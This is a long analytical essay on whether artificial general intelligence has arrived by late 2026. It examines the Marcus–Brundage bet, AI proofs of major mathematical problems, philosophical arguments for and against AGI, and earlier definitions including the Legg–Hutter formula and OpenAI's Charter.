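Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed to Marcus's next bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. The Metaculus forecasters gave him 17 percent. Marcus needs only a 9 percent chance, so his accepting the bet is weak evidence of how confident he was, and the terms include a note that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

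They left out physical tasks such as cooking because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable progress in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They kept the other four tasks from 2022.

| Task | In the 2022 list? | Wording that may decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Follow a new film | Yes | "know when to laugh"; inventing nothing |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | "reliably" |
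| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | No | no "obvious hallucinations"; New York Times quality |
| 4. Learn a new video game | No | "almost any" game, in minutes or hours |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs | No | no invented cases at all |
| 6. Write 10,000 lines of code | Yes | "bug-free" |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-level books | No | "little or no human involvement" |
| 8. Write Oscar-level screenplays | No | the same |
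| 9. Make Nobel-level discoveries | No | the same; "paradigm-shifting" |
| 10. Convert published proofs into checkable form | Yes | "arbitrary" |

Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts the next two, while the last four are at the limit of what people can do. A machine that completed the first six would also have to complete at least two of the last four for Brundage to win. A reader commented that three of those four were verging on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

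So the second bet is much harder for Marcus to lose than the first. This wasn't moving the goalposts, because no machine had met the 2022 terms, and the two men said openly that they had combined criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans. They also agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality. But it matters which list Marcus cites, because a machine that does the film, the novel and the proofs would satisfy the 2022 rule even if it never writes a decent screenplay.

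Marcus says no machine is close to completing either list. On 2 September 2026 he wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero." *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes him saying much the same the next day about Astra's predecessors. His forecast for 2025 was less bleak. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year, though he added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were solved.

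No judge has ruled on any of the ten tasks, and Marcus's "approximately zero" seems too low under the terms he signed. A task counts under those terms if it is technically feasible at modest cost, meaning roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so judges shouldn't count a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it. Marcus was counting recorded successes, which is a stricter measure.

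The case is strongest for the tenth task. AI systems now routinely write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Astra formalised and verified one of the major results of September 2026. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's original wording, Marcus and Brundage softened it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that existing libraries contain or that take a limited amount of extra reading. The terms are still strict, because the machine must get all 20 right. A machine that succeeds with 90 percent of papers has only a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 right (0.9²⁰), and it needs a success rate of almost 97 percent for an even chance.

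There is evidence that Astra can do the fourth task from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, where it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. But these puzzles are simple and played on a grid, and the bet requires "almost any new video game".

For the film, the novel, the biographies and the legal briefs, the dispute is mostly about reliability. Marcus was asking for reliability before the models improved. It was in his 2022 definition, and in 2023 he and Davis singled it out as the part that machines were furthest from meeting. But he has never given an error rate. His definition asks for reliability comparable to a human's, and people who have just seen a film also get things wrong, so a fair judge would count how often they do and hold the machine to the same standard. The coding task is stricter than the definition, since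 even a programmer who makes only one mistake per thousand lines would leave ten in a 10,000-line program.

### Original discovery and the mathematics of 2026

The ninth task, discovery, has been challenged the most. If it were a necessary condition for AGI, it would exclude almost every person, but it is more reasonable on a list where eight of ten tasks are enough. People also mention this sort of task as something a machine will not do for a long time.

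In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 6 October OpenAI released new results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts as 372 papers. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement had asked him whether such a proof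 was still several years off.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would gladly have said that if machines ever solved the Millennium Problems, that would be "the time to panic". He complains of a "shell game" in which people respond to each success by saying that nobody had ever doubted it, and then name something else that AI will do next year.

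He is probably describing something real, and he says he used to talk this way himself. But he is recalling what a group of people would have said, without naming any of them. They were also talking about when to worry that AI might take over the world, so a colleague who now worries a great deal has kept their word, even if they still don't call Astra AGI.

Litt left a better record. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything, and the discussion led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he had conceded by August 2026, before any of the results above came out. The bet was only about mathematics, so losing it didn't require him to concede anything about AGI.

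Predictions can be hard to score even when they are written down. *hurtling through 2026* discusses one of its author's ten predictions for the year, about a mathematics journal. The author thought AI had clearly met it, but on a closer look found it more ambiguous.

Other sceptics had asked for a different kind of discovery. In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind distinguished proving a conjecture from coming up with one worth proving. He asked whether a machine could have invented Go, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew. Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had put Navier–Stokes on a list of problems, so solving them doesn't meet that demand. Hassabis drew this distinction well before the results, though it would look evasive if someone first drew it in December 2026.

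Marcus is the clearest case, because he named discovery in 2024 and has commented on the mathematics several times since. On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*) called the model impressive and guessed that it would do best in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answer. In October, Marcus (2026, *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*) wrote that OpenAI's new system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or might have no generality at all. He said nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the system produced the proofs or how often it had failed.

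In November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the result was "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not mean AGI. He gave several reasons, some better than others.

Marcus says that Alpöge guided the models closely for months. This matters because the terms of the bet, set two years earlier, specified "little or no human involvement". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is much more enthusiastic about the results, but it also says that people still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. Marcus also argues that if AGI had arrived, the models wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide them. That doesn't follow, because nearly everyone would need a lot of help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and so would a machine with ordinary human intelligence.

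He also says the proof is 250,000 pages long and has so far yielded no new techniques or concepts. If it has still yielded none in a few years, that will be a good reason to deny that the proof is "paradigm-shifting", but two days after the announcement it was too early to tell.

His third reason is that the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Biology and business have nothing like it. Marcus deserves some credit here, because his view led him to make a risky prediction that has held up so far. He predicted in 2024 that methods of this kind would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and he repeated the guess about Astra a month before OpenAI's big release.

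He is less convincing when he compares the result to Deep Blue, because Claude also writes essays and computer programs. The method behind the proof may not transfer to other fields, but that wouldn't make the model narrow in the way Deep Blue was.

None of this moves the goalposts, because Marcus had never said that solving a famous problem would be enough for AGI, and the condition about human involvement was in writing before the results. But if a model proves something comparable without human guidance, he will have to argue that the discovery isn't "paradigm-shifting", or that mathematics doesn't count as science. If the judges accept AI mathematics for the ninth task and proof conversion for the tenth, Brundage can win without a Pulitzer-level book or an Oscar-level screenplay. He would need only the six tasks that he and Marcus expect of ordinary adults and experts.

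## The argument that sceptics retreat from every success

Gary Marcus put his conditions in writing before the results came in. The fullest arguments that AGI has arrived don't depend on showing that sceptics like him changed their conditions. They start from what machines can do, conclude that AGI is the best description of it, and then address why so many people still disagree. If these arguments are right, AGI is here even if every sceptic has been consistent.

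### Generality without perfection

In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reason roughly as follows:

1. Generality is what separates AGI from earlier AI. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers trained it for, and a general one also does tasks they never thought of.
2. The leading language models of 2023 were general in five ways. They covered any topic that people write about online, did many sorts of task, could in principle handle sound and images as well as text, worked in dozens of languages, and could follow instructions for tasks that were new to them.
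3. Their mistakes showed that they did some things badly, which is compatible with being general. Fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would take a superintelligence.
4. A good enough test of ability settles the matter. A machine doesn't also have to be conscious, or work in some particular way.

They predict that people will one day see these models as the first AGIs, just as they now see ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. The novelist Robin Sloan made the same point in January 2026: "The key word in Artificial General Intelligence is General" (quoted in Willison 2026).

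The comparison with ENIAC makes generality look more clear-cut than it is. In computing, generality has an exact meaning, because Turing proved that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine of the same broad type can, given enough time and memory. Nobody has proved anything equivalent for intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting under Daily Nous' report on the later *Nature* piece, suspects that much of the talk about general intelligence confuses Turing's result with whatever sort of intelligence people have. He thinks that people are clearly more general than thermostats, but that some artificial systems are so unlike us that neither they nor we are "more general", and we just have different ranges.

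The essay also claims less than its title suggests. It says the models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the result can be measured. Settling a quarrel between two employees takes intelligence, but it doesn't obviously meet those conditions.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide their critics' objections into empirical and prescriptive ones. An empirical critic says that a certain method won't produce AGI, a claim that good enough test results will disprove. A prescriptive critic says that a machine built by that method wouldn't be AGI even if it passed the test. They reject the prescriptive objection because a test should be sufficient by itself, and "if it is not, the test should be amended."

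That concession lets sceptics amend a test when a machine passes it while plainly lacking what it was supposed to measure, which is what sceptics often say they are doing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves call for better tests, because developers often tune models narrowly to the questions in an exam. The two can therefore object only to new tests introduced without a good reason.

The distinction is also hard to apply to some recent criticism. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a model meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't assess all of them. If a missing requirement affects what a machine can do, somebody should be able to write a test that reveals it, which would make the criticism empirical. If it never affects anything, it is hard to see why intelligence should require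 it. The difficult cases are requirements that matter only in rare situations nobody has thought to test.

Agüera y Arcas has since made a bolder claim. His book *What Is Intelligence?* dates AGI to about 2019, when language models beat the Winograd schema challenge, the test of what pronouns refer to. "Since then, we have simply been moving the goalposts," he writes, as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Google’s Blaise Aguera y Arcas*. But the models that did well in 2019 had received further training on similar sentences, and his 2023 essay with Norvig describes training for a particular task as typical of narrow AI. By that standard, beating the challenge this way was not evidence of generality.

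### Inference from behaviour

Chen and colleagues wrote in early 2026, when the models were much better, and they ask for more than breadth. They start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and require strong performance within each field as well as a range of fields. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in others from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.
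3. Machines deserve the same treatment. No person is perfect or masters every field, so a machine doesn't have to either, and it doesn't have to think in a human way.
4. Current models have given us more evidence than we usually ask of a person.
5. General intelligence explains this evidence better than the alternatives do.

In February 2026 they thought models had reached expert work, the second of their three tiers of evidence. The mathematical results of that autumn arguably belong in the third tier, revolutionary discovery, which they had said AGI doesn't require.

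Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it to diagnose measles from a rash and a fever, and the diagnosis is safe only if other illnesses explain the symptoms less well. The main rival explanation here is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding any of it. Johnson explains that people who hold this view expect the models to fail on truly new problems. Tree of Woe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, quotes the *Nature* piece's reply that the models can solve unpublished mathematics problems and that training them on computer code improves their reasoning about other subjects.

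Chen and colleagues write that hypotheses "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements" amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism." That is a fair description of anyone who said that language models could never solve unfamiliar problems, saw them do it, and now says the same about slightly less familiar ones, a pattern Lakatos would have called a degenerating programme.

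But many sceptics have not retreated, even if some could be called stubborn. In October 2026, the month OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restated its authors' old thesis that AGI is impossible, because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that would produce it.

The claim that AGI has arrived should also rule something out. The *Nature* piece often answers an objection by saying that people have the same weakness or that intelligence doesn't require the missing ability: models invent facts, but people have false memories; models need enormous amounts of training data, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year; models wait for instructions, but so did the Oracle of Delphi. Each answer may be right, but a defender who always has one is protecting the claim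 from evidence, much as a retreating sceptic does. Chen and his co-authors can reply that their claim could have been proved wrong, because models might have failed at expert work across several fields and didn't. Their reply would be better if they also named a future failure that would change their minds.

### Do people ask more of machines than of humans?

The step about equal treatment supports the goalposts accusation most directly. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, made this point in 2023. He defined AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people typically do. He added that some people now wanted a bar that most humans wouldn't pass, and that this "just shows how much progress has been made!"

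Marcus replied that Legg was the one who had moved the goalposts. He said that people are terrible at arithmetic with long numbers, but that he would never buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human. His example shows what customers want from a product, but it is a poor guide to intelligence, because a calculator isn't intelligent even if it never makes a mistake, and a mathematician can make many and still be intelligent. Demanding better reliability than a human's also goes beyond Marcus's own definition of AGI, which requires only comparable reliability.

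He gave a much better reply in the same post, listing things that ordinary people could do and the models of 2023 couldn't, or couldn't do reliably. People can cope with unusual situations on the road, answer questions about a film they have just watched, summarise a text without making things up, and follow the rules of chess after a short explanation. Requiring the same of a machine is not a double standard. Marcus also pointed out that two of the five tasks he offered Elon Musk in 2022 were beyond ordinary people, so part of his standard was already above the average person's ability before ChatGPT existed.

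Legg later named both bars. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he calls a machine "minimal AGI" if it can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He gave minimal AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, so although he had complained that the bar was too high, he didn't think machines had cleared the lower one either.

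Chen and his co-authors are right that it is unfair to require AI to make discoveries on the scale of relativity, which hardly anyone makes. But sceptics can point to more ordinary tasks. In 2026, Todd wrote that almost anyone could still outdo AI systems at running a project that lasts longer than about two days, such as having a bathroom decorated. Lists like his go out of date quickly, and this one may already be partly out of date. As long as such an item remains true, though, a sceptic can cite it without asking more of machines than we expect of people.

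Even under equal standards, the same evidence can deserve different weight for a person and a machine. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. So when a person passes a law exam, we can reasonably assume a lot about abilities the exam didn't cover. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. Researchers have to find out whether abilities go together in the same way in machines. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted in 2023 that models could pass the qualifying exams for law and medicine without being fully qualified to practise either.

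Chen and his co-authors say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We do, partly because we can infer more from weak evidence about a person. Six questions may be enough to show that a stranger on a train is generally intelligent, since we already know a great deal about what people are like.

A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, openly favours a higher standard for machines. Because machines have far more data, memory and energy than any person, the commenter suggests comparing the two with equal resources. Otherwise, the commenter argues, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

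Whether the amount of training matters depends on what we are measuring. The chess master who needed ten years is as good at chess as the one who needed one year, but most of us would expect the quicker learner to do better at a game new to both. If general intelligence includes the ability to learn new things, slow learning is evidence against having it. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher who also commented under Daily Nous' report, thinks the gap between an infant and a language model is too large for the chess comparison to apply. A model's defenders can answer that it learns slowly only in training and can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. A fair comparison would therefore give people and models the same short introduction to something new and compare how well they do.

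### Does it matter how a machine works?

Tim Maudlin disputes the idea that we should judge machines by behaviour because we judge people that way. He argues that when we call another person intelligent, we rely both on what they say and on our knowledge that they have a human brain, grew up and went to school. That background, he says, is evidence that they produce their answers in roughly the way we do.

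He compares this with telling whether something in a grocery store was grown. A quick look is usually enough, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. To use invented numbers, suppose that every real apple and half of the wax ones pass a quick look. If one apple in 1,000 is wax, an apple that passes has a 99.95 percent chance of being real. If 90 in 100 are wax, ten real apples and 45 wax ones will pass, so an apple that looks the same has only an 18 percent chance of being real.

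This seems right, so the fair-treatment premise needs revising, but behaviour can still be useful evidence. In the second shop, a closer inspection that only one wax apple in 1,000 would pass brings the probability back up to 99 percent. If we have reason to suspect imitation, we should ask for harder tests, and Chen and his co-authors can reply that expert work in many fields tests a system much more closely than small talk does.

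Maudlin doesn't accept that any amount of behaviour could be enough to establish intelligence. When another commenter asked whether a machine could ever convince him by its output alone, he answered, "No, of course not," and pointed to his imaginary look-up table. The table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and his co-authors need only show that intelligence is the best explanation for them. A table larger than the universe can't explain anything a real computer does. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

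*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), one of the replies that *Nature* published, makes a related objection to the inference itself. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for human thought, but that we can already explain what language models do by the fact that engineers built them to predict text. In his view, somebody would have to show behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain to establish AGI.

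Yet no computer could ever meet that condition, because a program's behaviour always follows from its mechanism. By Vannacci's reasoning, we would also have no grounds for calling people intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Nor does knowing that a model was trained to predict text explain why it gets a particular proof right. Leon Bergen, one of the authors Vannacci is answering, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful."

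The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that the dispute is about explaining evidence. He argues that because we know the magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, a more impressive trick wouldn't show that they do real magic. Likewise, he says, a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meaning, so better output is only better imitation. The analogy works if we already know that physical processing can't add up to understanding. But neurons also respond to chemical and electrical signals, so he would have to explain why brains are different. He refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for the full case. If that case succeeds, no achievement by a machine could count against it, and he has no predictions to retreat from.

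Agüera y Arcas now defends the opposite theory. In an interview with Poggio Lab, he argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever the system is made of, and that language models therefore really are intelligent. He traces intelligence back to the first self-replicating molecules. Even if his definition is correct, it is too broad to distinguish systems with *general* intelligence from other intelligent systems.

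Others object to how companies develop the models. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. This is a serious worry when the test stands in for something else, as an exam does, but much less so when the test is the thing we care about. Engineers, for example, build aeroplanes to fly and then check that they fly. Salvaggio grants something similar for software, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

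*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of another reply in *Nature*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, gives evidence that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could then do so with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to judge how reliable various news sources were. The verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people became less confident and the models tended not to.

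The news study is more useful here than an imaginary machine because it suggests that language models may struggle with decisions that depend on knowing how much they don't know. It can't show that all of them share this weakness, since newer ones may be better at recognising uncertainty. The reply's view of AI's mathematics has aged badly. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors played it down as quick recombination of existing techniques on sometimes obscure problems, a description that hardly fits Navier–Stokes.

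Evidence about how models work internally can also count in their favour. In a comment on Daily Nous' report, the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that researchers can now alter the activity inside a model and see what changes, and that the results sometimes support the view that the model is carrying out a step-by-step procedure. Anyone who agrees with Maudlin that the process matters should take those experiments seriously.

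### Agency, bodies and a shifting definition

Daniel Story noticed a problem in the *Nature* article's definition, which requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks *a human* can do. When critics reply that some of those tasks involve moving a body, the article calls this "an anthropocentric bias", although its own definition is based on humans. The article says that people would credit a disembodied alien that communicated by radio with intelligence. Story agrees that they might, but an alien that lacked some core human abilities would still not meet the definition.

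The authors could answer that motor control isn't cognitive. That would remove the inconsistency, but the argument would then depend on what "cognitive" means, and Feser complains that they never define the word. If a cognitive task is one that needs intelligence, their definition is circular. I think they could fix this by listing the tasks, but a list that leaves out whatever machines do badly would invite the same suspicion as a sceptic's new test.

 

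Will Conner's objection is about agency. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. Chen and his co-authors admit that today's models "do not form independent goals", but reply that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Conner says he would have asked a student for much more argument. He also finds the appeal to Stephen Hawking strange, since Hawking had a body and many goals of his own.

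A commenter in the Leiter Reports discussion supplied the argument missing from Conner's side, which is that general intelligence includes handling new and open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task. Something has to decide what is worth doing, the commenter argued, and if the user always decides, some of the generality is the user's. Another commenter replied that companies have commercial and safety reasons not to let their products choose their own goals, and that researchers have already experimented with agents that do.

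That reply shows that a lack of independent goals needn't be permanent, but not that AGI can do without them. Conner's demand also predates ChatGPT. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition supports requiring a machine to pursue goals well, but leaves open whether the machine must choose them. Requiring only the pursuit of goals seems more reasonable to me, because a person can follow someone else's orders very intelligently.

 

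The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, objects more to the question than to the argument. He thinks that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a tangle for one thing. AI may therefore have it in one sense and not in another. He also dislikes the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which makes people think of superintelligence and film robots, even though the authors distinguish the two. If Magnus is right, a believer and a sceptic can each be correct about different abilities without either having retreated.

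### What sceptics' motives add

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why commentators are reluctant to say that AGI is here. One is healthy doubt about the tests, which they share. The others are commitment to a rival theory of AI, belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Mikhail Belkin, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that the subject is "emotionally charged" because it threatens the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent, just as Copernicus and Darwin threatened earlier ideas about our place in the world.

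Sceptics' motives are not evidence about whether a machine has achieved AGI. They may explain why some people reject the arguments for AGI, but only if those arguments succeed, because otherwise the sceptics have made no mistake that needs explaining.

Motives can matter to a reader who doesn't have time to follow the arguments and wants to know how much weight to give the experts' disagreement. But then the motives of people who believe AGI has arrived matter too. Agüera y Arcas, for example, is a vice president at Google. It is also hard to predict how a motive will affect what someone says. People who fear for their jobs might deny that AGI exists, or they might loudly announce that it does in the hope that governments will act.

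A claim about motives can be checked. If the denials came from a belief in human uniqueness, one would expect the same people to be reluctant to attribute intelligence to animals. But Conner remarks that many experts who think intelligence needs a body readily attribute it to molluscs. Hofstadter, who was as attached to the human spirit as anyone in this dispute, still changed his mind about language models in 2023.

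## The reply that earlier definitions were too vague to be met

Some sceptics reply that the definitions of AGI in use before ChatGPT were too vague for any machine to meet, so there was never a fixed goal to move.

"Tall" is vague because it has borderline cases, and "bank" is ambiguous because it has separate meanings. "AGI" is both, since people have used it for several things, each with borderline cases. Speakers can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but to remove the vagueness they also have to say which borderline cases count.

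### Five definitions from before ChatGPT

Mark Gubrud's 1997 article described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this alongside the definition in the 2007 book that gave AGI its name. Its editors, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, wanted systems with a "reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones. Toner quotes another passage, which mentions a program's "own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions".

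The 2007 definition doesn't compare the machine with people, and its problem-solving requirement is easy to meet. GPT-4 could already solve a variety of complex problems in 2023. But the definition also includes having worries, and nobody knows how to find out whether GPT-4 had any. People who disagree about whether a model meets this definition may be looking at different parts of it.

Also in 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence, though not AGI, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In April 2018, OpenAI's Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI researchers have mostly avoided the term AGI and asked about "high-level machine intelligence". The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, which collects such terms,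 gives the wording as "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...".

The table lists what each definition fixes and what it leaves open.

| Definition | Which tasks? | Which humans? | How reliably? | How autonomously? | With a body? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gubrud, 1997 | "Essentially any" that need human intelligence | Open | Open | Open | Open |
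| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | "A variety" | No comparison | Open | To a "reasonable degree" | Open |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Every environment a computer could simulate | No comparison | A score with no pass mark | The agent chooses its actions but not its rewards | Any inputs and outputs will do |
| OpenAI, 2018 | "Most" valuable work | Open | Better than people, by an unstated measure | "Highly" | Open |
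| Researcher surveys | "Every task" | "Human workers" | Better than people, and cheaper | "Unaided" | Needed for physical tasks |

Some of these definitions are looser than others. "Every task" allows no exceptions, so a machine that can't plumb a bathroom clearly fails the survey definition, however well it writes. At the other extreme, "a variety" rules out little besides narrow programs like Deep Blue.

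### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's definition is the one that nobody can call vague. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they turned their informal wording into an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
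- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
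- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

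This example uses three environments. The first rewards an agent for pressing "up" and not "down". The second, a simplified version of one of Legg and Hutter's environments, rewards it for alternating between the two. The third is chess. The scores and complexities are invented, and describing chess would take far more than the 12 bits assumed here.

| Agent | "Up" pays (4 bits, weight 1/16) | Alternating pays (5 bits, weight 1/32) | Chess (12 bits, weight 1/4,096) | Υ |
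| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0469 |
| Plays perfect chess, otherwise acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0471 |
| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0688 |

The learner's total is 0.8/16 + 0.6/32 = 0.0688. Perfect chess adds only 1/4,096, so the chess machine barely beats an agent that presses buttons at random. Legg and Hutter wanted this result and rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

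But running a shop would also take a long program to describe, so doing it perfectly would add almost nothing to the score either. Two agents could have nearly the same universal intelligence even if an employer would hire only one of them.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Four years later, Legg and Veness still wrote in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that "building a practical intelligence test from it is not straightforward".

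Even a calculated score wouldn't settle whether a machine is AGI, because the formula has no pass mark. "Human level" can't serve as one, since nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide.

Changing the programming language can also lengthen or shorten the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable language. But a difference of only 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the source of the weights.

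The formula is still useful as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score to define progress in AI. But the formula's history suggests that vagueness wasn't the only problem with early definitions, since no one could have used even the most exact of them to tell that AGI had arrived.

### What would meet OpenAI's definition?

The Charter's definition had a much more practical use, because OpenAI attached a promise to it. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI therefore expected people to be able to recognise AGI, or at least its approach. The term later became part of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

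Philosophers use the word "precisification" for a way of making a vague expression exact. The word "most" alone gives the Charter's definition many precisifications. An economy might have 40 office workers who each earn £60,000 a year and 60 manual workers who each earn £30,000. If machines could outperform all the office workers but none of the manual workers, they could do 40 percent of the work counted by workers, but 57 percent counted by wages (£2.4 million of £4.2 million). They could do most of the work only if it were counted by wages.

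When AGI arrives also depends on which year's economy is used as the measure. When machines do a job cheaply, it usually pays less, so work that only people can do becomes a larger share of the valuable work that remains. Someone who measures against the economy of 2018 could therefore announce AGI earlier than someone who keeps updating the list of valuable work.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations. The company reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71 percent of comparisons. This is good evidence that models can do many well-specified office tasks, but the figure includes ties, in which the model didn't outperform the expert, and a person had written each task's instructions.

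Some newer results are harder to compare with the Charter. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 rating points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The ratings rank one model against another but don't show whether either is better than a person.

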